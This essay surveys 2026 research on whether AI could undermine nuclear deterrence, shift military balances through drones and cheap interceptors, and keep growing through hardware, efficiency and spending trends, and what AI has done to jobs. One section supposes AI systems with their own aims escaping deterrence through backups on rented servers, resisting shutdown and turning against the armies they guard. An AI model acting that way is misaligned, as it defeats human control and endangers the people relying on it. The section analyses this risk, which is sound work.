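In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has kept countries from being able to fully disarm a rival with a counterforce strike, which is an attack on the rival's nuclear forces. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, it is cheaper to add missiles than to stop them. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage.

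Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, mainly by taking over design, software and paperwork. He points to the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28–48% of spending, overheads 21–22%, and building and launching the remaining 31–51%. Eliminating research and overhead costs would cut total spending by only between a half and two thirds. A tenfold fall would also require AI to remove at least two thirds of the cost of building and launching. Some of that may be possible, because the prices of bought-in parts include research costs too. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand.

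Even if the price of a $10 million interceptor fell tenfold, it would only match the cost of the missile. But a leader with a far larger economy wouldn't need interceptors to be cheaper than missiles. With a hundred times its rival's income, it could afford to spend ten dollars for each dollar the rival spent.

Pimpale describes the attack in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* The attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most nuclear weapons are in known places such as silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons of truck-mounted launchers. Only the few submarines at sea would be hard to find. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, but leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order retaliation, and cyberattacks could slow them further.

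A moving submarine sometimes leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Lasers on satellites could find submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, since satellites would detect it only intermittently. In the 1980s, the United States could probably already locate most of the Soviet Union's missile submarines, though it has probably lost that ability against Russia and China.

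The faster undersea research imagined by Pruet and colleagues would make such tracking much easier. They add that researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make it practical to detect the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote. Their example assumes a tenfold speed-up, and they report wide disagreement about it. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by getting good predictions out of wrong theories.

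Missile defence would have to stop the warheads that the first strike missed. A strike that destroyed 95% of warheads, followed by a defence that stopped 98% of the rest, would eliminate 99.9% in total, the figure in the bottom row of the table. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. At that rate, stopping 98% takes five interceptors per warhead, so the whole stock could cover eight warheads. He imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit.

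He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build all this in two to five years. Very accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. The lower death toll could make a leader more willing to order the attack, though it wouldn't make the attack more likely to work.

### What the weaker state could do

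The weaker state would respond as its rival built satellites and interceptors, and Fearon lists some of its options. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, scatter decoys and move missile submarines into large lakes such as Baikal or Superior. It could also avoid missiles by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, and hiding them there. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly in response to American missile defences.

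Pimpale isn't worried by Poseidon because it can strike only coasts and would be slow enough for ordinary torpedoes to catch. He also expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the follower can produce the next. By his estimates, a country with a large AI lead could learn to track submarines in two to four years, but a new class of submarine would take five to seven years to build even if AI did most of the design.

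That race favours the leader only if the follower has to respond with better submarines. The follower could instead hide a bomb in a warehouse, where the satellites that track submarines can't find it. Pimpale cites a 2025 study by Stefanick, which concluded that new technology over the next 20 years will help submarines hide more than it helps others hunt them. He says this might not hold if AI put one side many years ahead.

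He also concedes that secrecy would be difficult. Several branches of the armed forces would need months to prepare the attack, and if word leaked, the target would send its submarines to sea and its mobile launchers onto the roads. Nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors. When the United States worked on missile defence in the 1980s, the Soviet Union built more warheads.

As a last resort, a country behind in AI could build bombs that produce as much fallout as possible, bury them on its own soil, and let the wind carry the fallout to an attacker. Pimpale thinks enough of these bombs could deter even a country far ahead in AI, although most of the fallout would land on the people who built them.

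Fearon has the stronger argument where arsenals are large, because the attacker has to succeed almost completely, all at once, with a plan it can't test. Small arsenals are more vulnerable to attack. North Korea shows how nuclear weapons protect weak states, but a state with a few dozen warheads and no submarines that could hide for long would be a much easier target than Russia.

The dispute could cause a war even if Pimpale is wrong. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can do. A government that feared losing its deterrent might sabotage its rival's data centres. It might also prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead had landed, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

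### Winning without getting what the war was for

Military superiority short of a perfect first strike also has limits. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger, another political scientist writing for Perry World House, argues that intelligence can't guarantee victory over an opponent who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose a general has enough troops to block only one of two mountain passes and tosses a coin to choose. Unless the attacker's AI can detect the troops, it will pick the open pass only half the time, however intelligent it is.

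Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 was a gamble, though it is often remembered as brilliant. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. AI might find the best gamble available, but it couldn't guarantee success.

Opponents also adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides used jamming and simple nets against drones. Machines rarely survive long at the front, so an army with excellent AI would still depend on how fast it could replace them.

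Political limits remain even after a military victory. The United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because people who suspect that a foreign AI wrote what they read may resist harder. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so he thinks even a nuclear monopoly wouldn't settle most disputes.

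These cases involve governments that needed something from the people they had defeated, such as obedience, work or a stable administration. A victor that wanted only minerals or land for solar panels, and had robots to do the work, would need far less cooperation. Robot soldiers would also spare it the casualties that turn voters against long occupations. Deterrence and popular resistance are much less effective at stopping a rival from outgrowing everyone else than at stopping an invasion. The leader in AI could collect sunlight at sea or mine the Moon without conquering anyone, as Shulman suggests it might, and few governments would risk the destruction of their cities to prevent that.

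### Technology that armies can't absorb

Many of the security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said the decisive factor was whether armed forces could put AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the military to someone whose jaw is wired shut being served a feast. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but didn't believe it in their gut.

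*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight obstacles, most of which have little to do with the quality of the AI. They include military culture, bureaucracy, politics, a weak industrial base and the demands of testing and oversight. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) likewise traces America's difficulties to its institutions.

The defence analyst Scharre (2026) finds the same pattern in older technologies. Britain developed the first aircraft carriers, but it put the air force in charge of naval aviation and fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War. Scharre also cites Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 had technology less than three years apart on average. Methods therefore mattered more than equipment. Chinese AI models trail American ones by a few months, less time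 than an army needs to adopt them.

Biddle's average is evidence that small technological leads aren't important, but it can't show what would happen if the gap were decades wide, as Shulman says it was in the 1991 Gulf War.

Armed forces can also change quickly under pressure. In 2007 the American defence secretary made armoured vehicles a priority, and the military fielded 10,000 of them in about a year and a half. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, writes that an AI system called Smart Maven made American targeting five times as fast, and that adding Anthropic's Claude made it ten times faster again. American forces then carried out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days.

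Lacey predicts that AI will run the opening battles of future wars and that any army that pauses for human decisions will lose them. If he is right, slow adoption limits military dominance only briefly, because the slower side is either beaten or learns to speed up. But he concedes that the loser may refuse to accept defeat, and that both sides could run out of drones and missiles before either wins. Human soldiers would then continue the war on the ground.

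### Cheap drones in many hands

Drones are the best evidence so far that some of the military power AI provides will spread. Scharre reports that Ukraine produces four million a year while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, even though the American economy is 140 times as large. Lacey puts Ukraine's output at eight million. A Pentagon programme begun in 2023 aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to buy 340,000 drones by 2027 for a little over $1 billion, or about $3,000 each.

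Small military drones grew out of a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, so no government could keep the technology to itself. Their software is spreading too. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres if jamming cuts off the pilot. Others fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored ones.

Such weapons have let weaker forces do expensive damage. Ukraine used drone boats and missiles to sink 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years. In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States used up about half its Patriot missiles. A Patriot costs $4 million, more than a hundred times the roughly $35,000 cost of an Iranian Shahed drone it can shoot down. Cheaper defences are coming. An American interceptor called Merops costs about $15,000, less than half the usual estimate for a Shahed, though some recent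 estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000.

Great powers can also use cheap drones. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, suggest that large numbers of them could help American forces defeat a major power with a bigger army. Designs spread much more easily than factories or chips. Scharre himself compares compute today to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age and wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. A weaker country might still do serious damage to one with automated factories, but it couldn't build as many drones.

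### Four contests in future warfare

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND researchers Burdette et al. (2026) examine which side AI is likely to favour in four military contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

They expect AI to favour quantity. Their reasoning, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts it, uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War:

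fighting strength = lethality of each weapon × (number of weapons)².

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets. Suppose 300 advanced jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, meet 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. Germany's first jet fighter had roughly this ninefold advantage over American propeller planes in 1945, and the law implies that three times as many propeller planes were enough to offset it. A crewed Chinese J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so three robotic fighters would cost about 64% as much as one J-20. However, the law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every opponent until one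 side is gone, whereas faster jets can choose when to fight.

AI could also make hiding easier by directing swarms of decoys, faking radio traffic and moving troops when no satellite is overhead. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers argue that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is weak protection, since an approximate answer is often good enough for an attacker. Missing data is a firmer limit, because no computer can analyse information that its sensors never collected.

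For the same reason, the researchers don't expect one brilliant AI to command everything from headquarters. Units at the front know things commanders at headquarters don't, so commanders will still do best to set goals and let local units decide how to reach them. In cyberspace, AI could help defenders most by writing software with fewer flaws. But an AI that guards a network is also a target, and an intruder who takes control of it gets access to everything it protects.

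Only some of these findings favor the weaker side. Deception and better software make that side harder to disarm, but a contest of numbers favors whoever has the most factories.

### Limits that would hold against AI systems

Fearon writes about states and says he has no considered view on AI systems with aims of their own. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the opponent values and can't protect, such as a government's cities and citizens. An AI system has neither, and copies stored elsewhere could survive the loss of a data centre. People could threaten to destroy the power stations and chip factories it relied on, but they depend on many of the same facilities themselves. The threat would also weaken as machines learned to build and repair their own. If copies had moved to rented servers, as Karnofsky imagines, people might not know where to aim.

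The uncertainty that deters a state might not deter an AI. A 6% risk of losing a city would stop most governments from attacking. An AI with backups might lose little from a failed attack unless people then managed to shut it down.

Limits on information would apply to AI systems as much as to states. An AI can't predict a coin toss it can't observe, and it would struggle to reach weapons that have no outside connection. But these protections depend on the opponent being an outsider. Secrecy and decoys are of little use if an army relies on an AI to guard its networks, choose its targets and plan its defence, and that AI turns against it.

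Popular resistance would restrain AI systems only while they needed human workers, for example to run power plants. Slow adoption protects people for now because people still operate most factories and weapons, though rivalry between states could speed up adoption. The spread of weapons among many countries could be a more lasting obstacle, since an AI would have to defeat or subvert each army separately unless the armies all ran the same software.

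## How fast hardware and efficiency improve, and what could slow them

Forecasts of vanishing wages and of runaway military leads both assume that AI will keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, and most people who doubt the forecasts accept that assumption. Measurements since 2023 support it, but better chips account for less of the growth than better software and bigger budgets do.

### What a dollar of chips buys

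Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, it added up the computing speed of all the chips sold, across 24 types, and divided the total by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. It then fitted a steady growth rate to the twelve results.

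Performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose about 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending still went on Nvidia's H100, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. Three years is a short time to measure such uneven growth, but a longer comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, or 49% growth a year.

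These figures use chipmakers' specifications, which real programs rarely reach. They also depend on what each price includes. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but its price is what Google pays suppliers, while the GB300's includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Competition could reduce that margin and make compute cheaper without any new technology. Epoch AI adds that chip prices leave out the considerable cost of servers, networks and buildings.

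The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI finds some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips enter the sales figures. The world's stock of AI compute has lately grown faster than sales because the 2023 surge was so large relative to the existing stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

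Most of the growth in sales of computing power comes from higher spending. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's price data rose about sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold.

### Work per watt

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace to price-performance. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the gain at roughly 40% a year, a figure from its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI projects that in 2026 leading developers will use 2.5 to 3 times as much power as in 2025 and get about four times as much compute, which implies an efficiency gain of 33–60%.

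Tests on realistic work show much bigger jumps between generations. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how many AI agents a system could run per megawatt if each agent had to receive 20 tokens a second. A rack of GB300 chips ran roughly 20 times as many as the older H200, Forkast reports. NVIDIA advertises that its newer Vera Rubin system produces up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt, but that is the company's own best result, for one model at one demanding speed.

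Agents benefit so much because running them depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, which a count of operations per second doesn't measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a broader index that includes both. By that index, capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Cheaper and dearer at once

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving a fixed benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the best available model rises three- to eighteenfold. The decline differs greatly between subjects. On a set of hard science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On competition mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For programming, they had only 13 data points, and the interval ranges from a price increase to a 32-fold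 fall.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so sellers can't mark them up much. They then divided out the improvement in chips. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests, with intervals from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. They used an older estimate of hardware progress, but Epoch AI's newer one gives almost the same result.

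The two price trends are compatible because one tracks the price of reaching an old score and the other tracks the price of reaching the record. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of computation becoming ten times cheaper while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation. Reaching the record then costs ten times as much as before, even though reaching last year's score costs a tenth as much.

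In July 2026 OpenAI priced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at a fifth of what it charged for GPT-5.5, its flagship from eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts 23 benchmarks with results for both models. Luna did better on 9 and worse on 14. On one test of recall from long documents, Luna scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%. Buyers got much of the older model's ability at a much lower price, but an employer whose work involved long documents would have noticed the difference.

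*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar split in price lists. The price per token halved about every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.6 years among mid-priced ones, but followed no clear trend among the most expensive. Some of this pattern comes from sorting the models partly by price, since a flagship that became cheap would have left its group. A high price also doesn't always mean a high cost to the provider. When the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its R1 reasoning model at 55 cents per million input tokens, OpenAI was charging $15 for o1.

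The falling price of AI matters to workers once AI can do their job. Even if AI then costs ten times as much as a worker, it matches the worker's cost within a year and a half, as with the $50-an-hour worker in the earlier example. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress depends on longer reasoning, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this burden shrinks quickly. In April 2025, scoring about 27% on a test of very hard mathematics took 43 million output tokens. That December, it took 5 million and cost about a third as much.

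The same reply gives reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly. Developers make cheap models partly by training small models to imitate large ones, and the small models tend to be brittle. The small models also do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may exaggerate the savings. Models below some size may not work as capable agents.

The rising price matters for work that only the newest models can do, because people could keep these difficult jobs for some time after AI learns to do them. Suppose AI can do one job today at a person's cost and learns a harder one each year, and each new job starts at three times the starting cost of the last. The job it learns in year four then starts at 81 times a person's cost. If the cost of doing a given job falls fivefold each year, AI takes another 2.7 years to match a person's cost. If starting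 costs rose eighteenfold a year instead, it would take more than seven years.

### How fast the AI workforce could grow

New compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency triples, so the number of AI workers that new chips can run grows 7.5-fold a year, as calculated earlier. If this year's new chips can run a million AI workers, next year's can run 7.5 million and the following year's 56 million. Older chips can run the more efficient programs too, so the total number of AI workers also grows about 7.5-fold a year once the stock of chips grows at the same rate as sales.

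The table varies the two rates. The slow-software rows assume that software improves 1.5-fold a year, near the bottom of the intervals that Gundlach and colleagues report. In the flat-budget rows, hardware growth comes only from the 49% improvement in chips.

| | New compute, yearly growth | Efficiency, yearly growth | New AI workers, yearly growth | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
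| Measured rates | 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 420 times | 24,000 times |
| Slow software | 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 3.75 times | 53 times | 740 times |
| Flat budgets | 1.49 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 89 times | 1,800 times |
| Slow software and flat budgets | 1.49 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 11 times | 56 times |

All four rows assume that owners devote a constant share of their chips to running AI rather than training it, that they use the savings for more workers of the same quality instead of better ones, and that efficiency improves as fast on jobs as on tests. Replacing 2.5 with the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity would be wrong, because Gundlach and colleagues removed only the hardware progress that shows up in chip specifications, so their threefold figure probably already includes some of the extra gain.

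*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in May 2026 that the company was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year before. That is close to the factor of 7.5, but it is only a rough check because newer models may also use more tokens for each task.

Software and hardware may not improve independently. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods to find out where past gains came from. An earlier estimate had put the improvement in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which modern language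 models use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

If gains grow with scale in this way, some of the apparent progress in software comes from growing budgets, and a halt in spending would slow that progress as well. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of commercial ones, and measured efficiency in training, not in running the models. Even so, the flat-budget row may be too optimistic. Other estimates of training efficiency don't settle the matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- to fivefold improvement a year based on two families of Meta's LLaMA models, with intervals that run from little or no gain to tenfold.

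### The physics of transistors

The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance times the square of its voltage. Halving the voltage saves three quarters of the energy, while halving the capacitance saves half. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) notes that voltages have effectively stopped falling, so chip makers have lost the more effective way to save energy. Capacitance still shrinks with each generation.

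Computers of the 1940s used about 100 joules per operation. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an operation on 16-bit numbers. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for standard transistor technology at around 0.1 picojoules. That leaves room for a sevenfold improvement over the H100, which would take about six years at 40% a year. Newer chips have already achieved part of it.

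Designers have ways around this floor. Operations on shorter numbers take less energy, and AI often works well with 8 or even 4 bits. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that more of the progress must now come from shorter numbers, better memory systems and software that wastes less of a chip's time. Numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, since halving 4 bits twice leaves one. Analogue circuits, which need far fewer transistors for each multiplication, might go further, but they would require a new kind of machine. Transistor physics therefore seems more likely to slow hardware progress in the 2030s than to stop it this decade.

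### Memory and factories

Memory is the tighter limit now. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by a special packaging process. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a shortage of memory that will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of only three suppliers of this memory.

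Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They could get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers, but more memory required new production capacity. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of AI chip component costs in two years, according to Epoch AI. Surveys cited in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* found that contract prices for DRAM, the broader class that includes high-bandwidth memory, rose 80–90% in one quarter around the start of 2026.

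High-bandwidth memory takes up about 23% of DRAM wafers. Converting the rest would raise its supply a little more than fourfold but leave no memory for phones and PCs. Demand growing 2.5-fold a year would absorb that increase in about 19 months. The same calculation for advanced processors gives about 28 months. Better designs would lengthen both periods by getting more out of each wafer, but growth at today's pace can't last beyond this decade without many new factories.

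### Electricity

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. If compute grows 2.5-fold and energy efficiency improves 40% each year, their power needs will grow about 1.8-fold a year. They would then need 170 gigawatts after three years and 550 after five, or about 18 times New York State's peak demand.

So far power has not held the industry back much. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. Epoch AI's researchers argue that people overrate power as a bottleneck in the United States. OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. Even if a few more years of growth are feasible, adding hundreds of gigawatts would be a different kind of project from adding tens.

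### Money

Rising budgets have driven most of the growth in compute, so a loss of funding could slow it before physical limits do. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or run down their savings to keep building.

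Spending on chips stayed strong in the third quarter. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, measured in compute, doubled from the second quarter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A slump in investment would slow the growth of the AI workforce without reversing it. If spending on chips halved and never recovered, improvements in price-performance would return the amount of compute sold each year to its old level in about 1.7 years. Memory shortages would ease, and Nvidia might have to accept thinner margins. A slump would threaten progress more if it lasted long enough to stop companies from building new chip factories, which take years to pay off.

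### Software without new chips

Tadepalli studies whether AI could keep improving if the supply of compute stopped growing but AI sped up the research that makes AI better. The result depends largely on how much efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, the gains from each round of research outweigh the extra effort the next round needs, and progress can accelerate, provided AI also takes over the remaining research tasks fast enough. Progress slows if efficiency less than doubles.

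Tadepalli's best estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, barely above the threshold, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress to 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need to run experiments and train new models. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting to use them, so 49% is probably too high.

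### Do richer developers stay ahead?

A developer that spends more every year might be expected to pull further and further ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that its lead will eventually shrink. They start from a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

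where C is the compute used in training. The 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks as C grows, but ever more slowly, and ten times the compute removes only about 30% of it.

Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 in the first year. One keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4 times better each year and algorithms that get 2.8 times better. The table shows the part of each developer's loss that more compute can still remove.

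| Years | Rich developer's budget | Removable loss, poor developer | Removable loss, rich developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.03 |

The performance gap between a rich developer and a poor one peaks after a little more than three years. By then the rich developer has made most of the gains that more compute can bring, and the poor one catches up as compute gets cheaper. The rich developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that take several correct steps in a row, because small differences in accuracy at each step compound.

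Market data give the argument mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between models priced from 50 cents to $1 per million tokens and the best model at any price narrowed quickly on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but the gap between small and large models on the same test stayed level or widened.

Later work on the origin of algorithmic progress, by an overlapping group of researchers, weakens the assumption that small developers get the full 2.8-fold yearly improvement from new algorithms. The largest gain the researchers could find at small scale was a hundredfold from 2012 to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. If the poor developer improves at that rate, the gap after ten years is about 0.25 instead of 0.09, so it still closes, but much later.

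The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for this kind of training. They also make an exception for contests, where a slight edge can win most games. This exception matters for war and cyber-defence, where a rival looks for the situations its opponent handles worst.

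None of this narrows the gap between AI and people. The poor developer keeps up only because its $1,000 buys nearly four times as much effective compute each year, and human brains don't improve this way. Diminishing returns might limit how far AI surpasses the best human experts in quality, at least for models that only imitate text, but they don't limit how cheap an AI of a given quality becomes or how many copies its owners run.

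Workers could even be worse off if poor developers caught up, because competition between sellers of equally good AI would push its price down towards the cost of running it. Weaker states would gain more than workers. A country with a hundredth of its rival's compute might have AI that was nearly as clever, although it could run only about a hundredth as many copies.

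## Where AI outperforms people now, and what has happened to jobs

Cheap AI can push down a worker's pay only if it can do that worker's job. By late 2026, AI could solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, yet it failed at most of the long office projects in one broad test. American payroll records show fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no general loss of jobs.

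### Mathematics and software

An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly nine decades, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. The problem is whether the equations for flowing water and air can break down. In October 2026 OpenAI released more results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

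An AI proof that no mathematician could have found doesn't take work away from anyone, and it may create some, since people have to check and explain results that a computer can't verify.

Software is a better guide to AI's effect on jobs, because companies pay millions of people to write it. In one test, AI systems had up to 12 hours to improve each of 100 scientific programs. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts' solutions on 86 of them.

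Repairing a program is often harder than speeding one up. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports the results of a test by VentureBeat journalists. They planted five kinds of bug in a real program of about 8,400 lines and gave four models three attempts each at every kind.

| Model | Successful attempts, out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per success |
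|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

A programmer who earns $50 an hour would have to fix a bug in under four minutes to match Opus's price. Someone also has to check which nine of Opus's 15 attempts worked. At ten minutes per attempt, this would cost $125, more than four times as much as the AI, and raise the price of a working repair to about $17. Good automatic tests would remove most of that cost. All four models fixed the simplest bug every time, and none fixed the hardest, in which two errors masked each other.

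### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

Tests usually have a clear task and a clear answer, which much paid work lacks. The best evidence on messier work comes from research staff at AI companies, who hand tasks to AI agents all day.

The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete such tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By type of task, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

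OpenAI described its method in an earlier report, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier read real sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. It updated the method for November, but the figures still come from tasks that researchers chose to give the agent, and nobody gave the same tasks to people for comparison.

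That choice matters because the mix of tasks changed during the year. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, and agents succeeded at 80% of tasks that involved monitoring runs and 25% of those that involved writing serving code. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI found in September that agents were spending much more of their effort on monitoring. Some of the doubling could therefore reflect better delegation, though the data aren't enough to tell how much.

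A success rate of 46% can still save a lot of time. If a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and does it personally whenever the agent fails, the agent saves 83 minutes of work on average. Delegating saves time overall if writing the request and checking the result take less than 83 minutes, compared with a limit of 41 minutes in March.

These agents can cost as much as a professional when they work on hard problems. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000, so the average was at least $3,260. The Rundown AI adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Each hour that an agent ran therefore cost at least about $70 on average, more than the $50 an hour that the worker in the earlier example earns. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's own costs are lower than its list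 prices and an agent may do more or less work in an hour than a person does.

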